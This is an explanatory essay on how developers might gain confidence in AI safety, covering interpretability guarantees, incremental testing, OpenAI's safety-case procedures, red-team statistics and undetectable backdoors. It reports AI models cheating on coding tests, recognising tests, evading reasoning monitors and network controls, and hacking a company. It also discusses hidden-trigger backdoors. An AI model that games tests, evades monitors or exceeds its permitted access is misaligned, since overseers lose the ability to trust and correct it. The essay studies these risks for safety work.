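*Competing with sampling* describes how the approach became much more concrete in 2025, when the Alignment Research Center set out to outperform random sampling. The researchers conjecture that they can always match sampling by calculating from a network's structure, provided they also know how training or selection produced the weights. This bold claim implies, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program will beat another without having them play.

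*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network, called a multilayer perceptron, over random inputs drawn from a bell curve. The algorithm carries a statistical description of the inputs from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. The description starts with averages and correlations, and adds finer departures from a bell curve as the computing budget allows.

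For a single unit the calculation fits on one line. If the signals arriving at the unit add up to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit passes on positive totals and blocks negative ones, its average output is

1 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399

Someone who ran 10,000 random inputs instead would typically miss this by about 0.006.

In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical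 error was still under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer than that. A developer who could train a model against such estimates might teach it to avoid a disaster that never occurred in training.

But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The theoretical guarantee is also an average over random networks, so we can infer little from it about a trained one. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. In the center's earlier experiments on small transformers, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that used the weights did better than naive sampling but worse than the best methods that didn't use them.

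The center has since opened the problem to outsiders. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, again for random networks. The center's partner AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

A trained network is far from random, so presuming independence everywhere will give badly wrong answers. Someone has to identify the structure that training created, which is possible only if that structure has a description short enough to use. The center is optimistic because of a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

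Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits that transform strings of 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, and each has about a 1 in 32 chance of an output ending in five zeros. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so is

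(31/32)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 8 in a quadrillion

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reason for it that one could write down fairly briefly and a fixed program could check quickly. For 99 per cent of random circuits, the program must also reject every reason it is given. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open statement that most specialists believe is false.

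Nobody has proved the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture would imply much stronger versions of itself. The center says that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained in this sense and change direction.

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a reason exists, not that anyone can find it. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer could scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could, in any reasonable time, learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A network's weights could be equally unreadable. The center therefore plans to watch a network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial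 example, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". They have also spent very little time on how to describe the requests that real users send, or on a mathematical definition of what the system should be trying to do.

### When a new model replaces the old one

An explanation describes one set of weights. Further training changes those weights and can switch the network to a different solution, as in the last section's example. The old explanation then no longer fits.

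Compact proofs offer a partial answer because the theorem holds for any weights, so only the program has to be rerun for a new network. Gross and colleagues interpreted one network in detail, ran the same programs on all 151 networks, and then tested the method on 604 more that handled sequences of other lengths. If a new network works differently, the program returns a low but valid bound, so the developer can see that the guarantee has been lost.

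The guarantee carries over to a successor only if the successor's design still meets the conditions of the theorem and its weights follow the known mechanism closely enough to give a useful bound. The specification and the range of inputs must also still fit the work the successor does.

The 151 networks differed only in their random starting weights, whereas a more capable model could learn mechanisms that its predecessor lacked. Someone would then have to interpret the new model and write a new program for it. If this takes longer than training the next model, the guarantee will always be out of date. Following the network throughout training would avoid the delay in principle, because the explanation would be updated as the network learned, but that depends on the method the center has not yet made work on a simple case.

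### Explanations of a stand-in

A more basic doubt about explanations of large language models is whether they describe the model at all. A model's units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a stand-in, such as a crosscoder, to reproduce the units' activity using features that people can label. They then interpret the stand-in's features as if they were the model's.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how this could mislead a safety auditor. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features about pathogens, so the auditor blocks it. After a slight rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, so the auditor lets the request through.

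They tested stand-ins for five small open models. The worst result came from a stand-in for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 or 9 of its 20 strongest features in place in the most affected layer, and when a language model rewrote the sentence, about 2 remained. Other stand-ins kept more of their features, and one kept about 15 after a single synonym. GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word in 21 per cent of the single-synonym cases, and in those cases a faithful stand-in should change too.

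Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification to measure the gap between the stand-in and the real layer. For GPT-2, they certified a limit on the gap in every layer, over a range of inputs that included the reworded sentences. The limit grew in the later layers, but so did the largest errors they found by deliberate attack, so the growth was not only a result of the verification method overestimating the gap. Similarly, the reconstruction of the story-writing model preserved over 90 per cent of the first layer's contribution to performance but only 13 per cent of the last layer's.

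In reply to their own criticism, they argue that better training helps. When they trained one GPT-2 stand-in with the verifier's limit as part of the objective, the certified gap shrank by about 90 per cent and the stand-in used fewer features. Even so, they could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive rewording. They also had to certify each layer separately, because the verifier can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

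A gap in the explanation of a network is less dangerous in a compact proof than in an audit. The proof assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so a gap visibly weakens the bound. An auditor who reads a list of features may not know that the important one is missing. To avoid such gaps, the Alignment Research Center wants to account for everything the network learned. It doesn't require that a person could understand the account, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that the structures that matter for safety will make sense to people.

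### Interpretability as evidence

Many researchers are not aiming for a guarantee. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent survey, sorts the work into six orientations. Researchers with the "ambitious" orientation seek complete understanding of a network, which a bound on its behaviour would seem to require. Those with the "pragmatic" orientation judge methods by whether they help with particular safety tasks, such as monitoring a model or steering it away from unwanted behaviour. By mid-2024, researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, but Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether present methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as deception. Among the risks they list is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

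Evidence from inside a model could be valuable even without a guarantee, because it might separate systems that behave identically. Testing alone could take the developer in the section on the theory-first view no further than odds of 60 to 10 in favour of "safe", or about 86 per cent. Suppose she now adds an internal monitor that sounds an alarm on 90 per cent of pretenders and 5 per cent of safe systems. If it stays silent, the odds become

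(60 × 0.95) to (10 × 0.10) = 57 to 1

and her confidence rises to about 98 per cent.

Researchers can estimate the 90 per cent figure by training models to deceive and counting how many the monitor catches, but a model that became deceptive without such training might differ internally. If the monitor catches only 20 per cent of those models, the odds that the model is not deceptive after a silent run are 57 to 8. She is then about 88 per cent confident, hardly more than before she installed the monitor.

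## The view that testing in small steps can replace a guarantee

The developer with the internal monitor has no guarantee, but she has one more way to catch a bad model. She could add more checks, fix any problems she finds, and move on to a system only slightly more capable than the last. Some researchers think this is the best anyone can do in the time available and may well be enough. Three leading AI companies, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, work in roughly this way.

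### Why they don't wait for a theory

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach for systems up to the level of the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They accept that other methods could offer more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, because they find it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030. They therefore concentrate on methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training.

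The approach depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities should not make large jumps if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. A single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete would very probably cause a major problem that nobody had foreseen. With smaller steps, developers have a chance to discover from each new model which of their assumptions no longer hold. They can then plan for the next few increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later. Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence to future work.

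Progress that is continuous in this sense can still be fast. Shah and colleagues think AI might accelerate its own development so much that many small steps fit into a few months. People would then have little time to notice a fault, and AI might have to do more of the safety work. They also see no reason for AI to stop at human level, so beyond that level they would use AI systems to help people check other AI systems.

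However, a weaker system may not understand what a stronger one is doing. Paul Christiano has suggested training a planner and a supervisor as two parts of the same network, with access to the same data. The planner is rewarded for good plans and the supervisor for accurate answers about them. Anything the network learns that would help the planner invent a dangerous plan can then also help the supervisor recognise one. This could still fail if human judgements aren't good enough, even with the supervisor's help, or if the network earns its rewards only so that it can pursue some other goal later.

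Sceptics expect abrupt changes that make the old checks useless. For example, a system with internet access might start to keep notes online, and researchers who examined only its weights would miss part of its thinking. Christiano proposes looking for such changes in models that are not yet dangerous. If a safety method relies on understanding a model's internals, researchers can give a harmless model a notebook and see whether they still understand the model. If the method relies on the model being unable to tell a test from real use, they can measure whether it can. He would choose methods that have no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. He accepts that, in principle, a network and its notes could together carry out a harmful plan that the network itself never represents.

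### The argument as an induction

The argument is an induction like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted for agents that build their successors, but it uses tests instead of proofs. It needs four parts.

1. **A base case.** Today's system has a serious undetected fault with a probability of at most δ₀.
2. **A step.** If a system is safe, developers can use it along with their other checks to examine the next one. A serious fault in the new system then gets through with a probability of at most δ.
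3. **A limit on step size.** The step works only if the new system is at most s more capable than the old one.
4. **A bound on accumulated error.** After n steps,

chance of an undetected fault somewhere in the chain ≤ δ₀ + n × δ

The bound holds even if errors at different steps are connected. Smaller steps don't automatically help, because a total gain of G takes G ÷ s steps, which makes the second term (G ÷ s) × δ. If halving s only halves δ, the term stays the same. It falls only if δ shrinks faster than s, for instance to a quarter when s is halved. If some faults get past the checks however small the step, taking more steps makes the term larger.

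There is some reason to expect δ to fall quickly, because a predecessor almost as capable as its successor should be a much better checker. But only experiments could establish how quickly it falls.

### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Sam Bowman, describes how developers might take a single step. The title refers to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

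Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and audit it several times during training, using many methods each time. If they find a sign of misalignment, meaning that the model acts against their intentions, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training to an earlier point and try again. Once the audits find no more signs of misalignment, they release the model gradually and continue to monitor it. If they keep failing in the same way, they should change plans and explain why the problem seems intractable.

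Bowman doesn't expect a theory that predicts whether a particular attempt at alignment will succeed, at least not soon, but he thinks developers can notice when one has failed. None of his checks would be reliable alone, but he expects about half a dozen together to be enough for systems roughly as capable as human experts. To evade them all, a model would have to keep any sign of the attempt out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that researchers can read, and also tell a real opportunity to misbehave from many artificial ones.

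Bowman gives an early example from Anthropic's work. In tests, partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks to get a high score, and the developers partly corrected this by adjusting the training. This is modest support, since cheating on code is far easier to spot than a plan to deceive. Bowman acknowledges that his approach largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence.

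### How small chances add up

The case for many checks depends on how far they fail independently. Suppose that one new model in ten starts out with a serious fault, that developers fix every fault they find, and that each of six checks misses 30 per cent of faults. If the checks are independent, the chance that all six miss a fault is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07 per cent

Suppose instead that one fault in 20 is of a kind that all six checks miss, perhaps because the model recognises that it is being tested. Each check still misses 30 per cent of faults overall, so developers who measured the checks one at a time would see no difference.

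| Checks | All miss a given fault | A fault gets through in one step | At least one gets through in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, independent | 0.07% | 0.007% | 0.15% |
| Six, with a shared blind spot | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| Twelve, with the same blind spot | 5.0% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The shared blind spot makes the risk over 20 steps more than 60 times as high, and doubling the number of checks hardly reduces that risk. Ariane 5's backup unit likewise failed because it had the same flaw as the main unit.

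The table also assumes that the checks stay equally good, which they may not. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The checks therefore have to improve along with the models. If six independent checks start as in the table and the chance of a fault getting through doubles at every step, the accumulated risk passes 10 per cent at the eleventh step.

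Supporters can reply that a missed fault need not be permanent. If each step carries the 0.5 per cent risk from the table, and developers have an even chance of finding an old fault at each later step, only about 1 per cent of generations would carry an undetected fault in the long run. This is a good reply if people can undo the damage a faulty model does in the meantime, but not if one such model could take control. Finding the fault also requires new evidence, for instance from real use, because the checks that missed it once may well miss it again.

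Retraining a model until it passes creates another problem, which Bowman calls selection pressure. Each round discards models that the checks catch and keeps any that they miss. In the next table, each attempt is a fresh draw and safe models always pass.

| Share of attempts that give a safe model | Chance that the model that passes is unsafe, with six independent checks | The same, with a shared blind spot |
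|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.07% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.7% | 83% |

In the first row, developers need about two attempts on average. In the second, with independent checks, they need about 93. Developers should therefore trust a model less if it passes only after a long run of failures. Real training could be better than this, because developers learn from each failure, or worse, because they may be teaching the model to get past the checks. Bowman thinks excellent versions of all his checks might keep working for thousands of rounds, but with only two or three of them, a handful of rounds could let a dangerous model through.

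He wants researchers who know every check to build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them, to look for blind spots the checks share. If they succeed, the developers have found a gap, but failure is only indirect evidence of safety, since a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

### Carlsmith's intermediate view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with much of the theory-first diagnosis but is more hopeful about experiments. In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Once safety depends on an AI system's motives, the system will have opportunities to take control that it must turn down. Developers can't safely test whether it will turn them down, because if it failed a real test, they might not get another chance. They have to infer the answer from how it behaves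 on inputs that are safe to test.

People often infer how someone would act in a situation they have never seen him in. You can be confident that your best friend wouldn't kill you if he had the chance, even though he has never had it. Carlsmith also points out that a system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every imaginable one. But more capable systems will face new dangerous inputs, so developers will have to make the leap from safe tests to dangerous inputs more than once, and each leap must succeed on the first try. Success on the first leap would be meaningful evidence for the method and would give developers a capable assistant for the next.

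He says the inference is harder if people can't judge complicated work even on safe inputs, or if the system is trying to mislead them. He also says that fewer tests are safe to run as systems become more capable. A system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at all, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on ordinary computers. This is a problem for the induction because developers may have less evidence for the later steps, even if every step is the same size.

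To make the leap, Carlsmith relies on transparency and behavioural science, which here means systematic experiments on what AI systems do. People already predict one another mostly from behaviour, with little help from brain scans. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and limited by ethics, whereas researchers can run an AI system on a huge number of inputs, change one detail of its training and run them all again. Carlsmith notes that ethical limits might apply to AI systems too if they deserve moral concern. He imagines a button that summarises a system's behaviour on every safe input researchers can access. They could press it after every change to the system and gradually work out a theory of AI psychology that predicts the results.

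Understanding AI systems as well as people understand each other would not be enough, however, since few people would give a friend the power to take over the world. Transparency could help, and researchers might achieve it by learning to read the internals of existing networks, building agents from components that communicate in readable form, or moving to a new kind of AI that is easier to understand.

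Carlsmith's plan starts with a system that follows instructions on safe inputs. Researchers then establish that it isn't doing so just to mislead them about how it will behave later. Something else about dangerous inputs could still stop it from following instructions, but that problem is easier because the system isn't trying to hide the answer, and researchers can study similar changes on safe inputs. Finally, the instructions must forbid seizing power, which he thinks is relatively simple.

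The treacherous turn mainly threatens the second stage, where the evidence comes from a system that may be lying. Carlsmith says the available methods could easily fail there. He also leaves open whether behavioural science and transparency can close the remaining gap between safe inputs and dangerous ones, and he doubts that his outline counts as a plan.

### What OpenAI now requires

According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It took this as support for releasing models in stages. But the correction came only after testing had missed the failures, and it worked because they were visible and the company could still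 switch the model off.

OpenAI also slowed down after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Meanwhile, it planned to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

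OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is a significant concession for a method based on small steps, because evidence from one level is worth less at the next if each level brings new complexity.

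The documentation has to cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

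Some of the rules are meant to keep training from undermining the checks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested before further progress is blocked. The automated graders that reward a model are not allowed to see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide any reasoning that looks harmful. This should reduce the selection pressure that worries Bowman.

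OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends the scheme beyond training. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before moving it from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During research, when OpenAI has least reason to trust a model, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Models in training have no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out. It relies more on alignment and other controls as a model gains access to real systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, adds that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It also reports that OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one evaded network controls in September.

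Outside assessors are to examine some of the evidence. As Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts, six people from Apollo Research, which specialises in AI deception, will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims:

- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it in internal use
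- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it

These are close to the premises that the inductive step needs. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors, but complains that they have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same access.

### Measuring the size of a step

The induction also needs a way to measure how much more capable each model is than the last. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes that all developers agree on capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether developers can still monitor the model. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the idea builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted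 developers to agree in advance what monitoring improvements each threshold requires.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is the loss in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

If the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4, perplexity falls from about 12.2 to 11.0. This measure is useful because developers can forecast loss before training, so they would know roughly how large the next step would be. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text on average, so a small improvement can accompany a large change in one dangerous ability. It also does not change when a developer gives the same model a new tool or more time to think. A limit on step size would therefore depend heavily on the other evaluations, which OpenAI has yet to specify.

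### The criticism from safety engineering

Engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and reactors have other objections besides the lack of rigour. Feakins and colleagues, who criticised the focus on release before OpenAI's guidelines came out, argue that it isn't enough for a developer to have found no problems. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. They also test what happens when a bird hits it, but such tests are one step in a much longer argument that the engine is safe.

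They also criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each phase, such as one for pretraining alone, because early decisions affect later risks. For example, a developer might choose a design that performs better but whose reasoning nobody can read, which would make all later monitoring harder. They warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer had already decided to do.

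Some of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise does consider development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it briefly discusses the whole life of a system, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

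OpenAI's September guidelines partly address their complaint because they apply long before release, and the written dissent is a sensible defence against safety that exists only on paper. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and the November scheme reviews each stage separately. Even a single case for the whole process would be weaker than one for an engine. Engineers can usually explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but AI developers understand far less about how a change to the training data will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

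### Whether the last step is like the others

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion, because they think the step to a system that could seize power is fundamentally different from the others. In terms of the induction, developers can't measure δ for that step beforehand or rely on repairing the system afterwards. A hundred successful steps would show how well the checks work when people can survive a failure.

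Those who favour small steps concede part of this. Bowman expects both the training methods and the checks to start failing once systems reason far better than people, and Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence for later. Both hope that by then AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. So the disagreement is largely about whether developers can trust systems of roughly human ability to do that research, and whether it can be finished before developers take the next steps. Bowman would add that competition and regulation have to leave enough time.

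Some experimental results would worry supporters of testing in small steps. Christiano describes a laboratory model that behaves well until it is capable enough to disable its overseer, and then does so without any earlier failed attempts. He thinks such a demonstration could persuade the leading companies to slow down. Bowman would doubt his checks if researchers built a misaligned model that passed them all, and would reconsider the whole plan if retraining kept failing in the same way.

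Clean test results would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a theory strong enough to predict how a system will behave when it gains options it has never had. Suppose researchers had a theory that let them forecast, before training, at what level of capability a model would begin to disobey when it believed nobody was watching. If the forecasts kept coming true, supporters of small steps would have good reason to rely on that theory for the next model. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that physicists also made thousands of correct predictions with Newton's laws before finding that the laws fail near the speed of light.

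## How far test results reach beyond the tests

Supporters of small steps and their critics disagree about what we can infer about the next case from a run of successes. Statistics gives an exact answer if the tests are drawn independently from the same distribution as real use, the tester recognises every failure, and nobody changes the model afterwards.

### Three divided by the number of tests

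If a model fails on a share p of requests, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can exclude any p so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest p she can't exclude is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

The first section's figure of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 clean tests comes from this calculation. To exclude a failure rate above one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure.

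Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts. A model that passes them all probably gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 174 prompts of that kind. But a model that gives harmful answers to one in 1,000 would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing the whole set.

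Kaur doesn't conclude that such tests are worthless. For a developer who claims to have halved the harm rate, the table shows how far results on the 520 prompts shift the odds between the old rate and the new one.

| Old harm rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the old rate |
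| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.9 to 1 for the old rate |

In the first row, the old model would have produced about five harmful answers, so seeing only one suggests an improvement. In the last row, seeing no harmful answers is almost no evidence of improvement, because either model would probably have produced none.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If the prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.6 to about 2 per cent.

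Skilled attackers who adapt to a model's answers can learn much more from each attempt. Suppose a team's campaigns succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to shift the odds as far in the case shown in the table's second row. If the team's campaigns also succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5. To measure the 90 per cent figure, the team has to practise on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that the figure will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test.

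### Why testers of flight software gave up on sampling

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago. Civil aviation requires some critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). If a system just met this standard, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

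Engineers had hoped to save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required standard. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

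Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate is one joint failure in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years, probably see none, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicted. The same problem affects the six checks in the last section, since a developer who has never seen all six miss the same fault has learned very little about how often they will.

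Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after it has run for t hours without failing. Under their version of "no prior opinion",

chance of surviving another s hours = t ÷ (t + s)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Anyone who claims after such a test that the program has an even chance of surviving a million hours must have been nearly that confident in it before the test.

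A repair can introduce a new fault, so the system has to build up a clean record again after each repair. Retraining a neural network poses the same problem more severely, because it can change every weight.

Unlike aircraft engineers, people who test language models can run thousands of copies at once and don't have to wait for a ten-hour flight to finish. A large company can afford to run three million short requests, but somebody also has to judge three million answers, and the work starts again with the next model. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit.

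Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for their reliability came from many copies in everyday service. A company with a popular AI model can collect evidence just as quickly, but only after exposing the public to the risk.

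### When the tests come from a different source

As with the two barrels in the first section, passing every test doesn't limit how often a system can fail in use unless something links the test requests to real ones.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known set of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users. Prompts within the test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test sets may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

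Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester can be in this situation. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose makers rarely tested it in snow, driven by someone who lives where it snows all winter. In the general version, an unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. These make up a share ε of the test inputs and a share δ of the inputs in use. L is the extra loss on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester draws m inputs at random, sees only the model's outputs, and estimates the average loss in use. For at least one of the two models, her expected error is at least

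(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Let ε be one in a million, δ one half and L equal to 1. After 100,000 tests, the unavoidable error is at least

0.125 × 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.11

There is about a 90 per cent chance that the 100,000 tests contain no trigger. The tester then gets the same results from either model, even though one of them causes an extra loss of 0.5 per request once deployed. Her safest estimate of that loss is 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 whichever model she has. The theorem gives a lower figure for this error because its proof counts an estimate's error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

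More tests reduce the error. The limit falls to about 0.05 with a million tests and to 0.006 with three million. But the tester doesn't know ε, so she can't tell when she has done enough. She could still get a guarantee from the earlier rule that the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in tests. Since w is 500,000 here, three million tests without a failure would guarantee only that the failure rate in use is at most 50 per cent. To guarantee at most 1 per cent, she would need 150 million tests without a failure, and she would have to know w.

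The theorem does not prove that trained models have such triggers. Srivastava constructs the worst case, assuming that the unsafe model shows no sign of its fault on other inputs. Real faults often show some sign elsewhere; a car that handles snow badly, for example, may also be a little unsteady on wet roads.

He also assumes that the tester draws inputs at random. Most red teams choose each attack in the light of earlier results, and his bound for them is far weaker:

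(ε × L ÷ 4) × (1 − m × ε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0000002, roughly 500,000 times smaller than the first bound. Srivastava scatters the triggers at random so that even a tester who can choose any input can't pick one that is more likely to be a trigger. But real users then meet triggers as rarely as the tester does. Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use will usually follow some pattern, such as the presence of snow, and a good tester might guess it. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on a fixed random sample, but a weak one against relying on a resourceful red team.

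### Triggers that no tester can guess

A malicious developer can choose a pattern that nobody will guess. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a request contains a secret string of 128 random bits. A tester who tried a billion strings a second for the age of the universe would have less than a one in a hundred billion chance of finding it.

Someone who could read the model might still find the secret inside it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how to avoid this with digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its behaviour if it finds one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key cannot find, in any reasonable time, even one input on which the altered model differs from the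 original. For some simple kinds of network, they also built backdoors that a tester cannot feasibly detect even by inspecting every weight.

Srivastava proves a similar result in which the people who supply inputs during use hold the secret. Every real input can then be a trigger, while a tester with limited computing power almost never finds one. The result fails if the tester can compute the function the model uses to recognise triggers, because she could then make them herself.

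Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident. These results therefore matter mainly to people who don't trust a model's developer, or whose own staff may have tampered with the model, and they can't rule out a backdoor with any amount of testing.

### Models that differ only outside the tests

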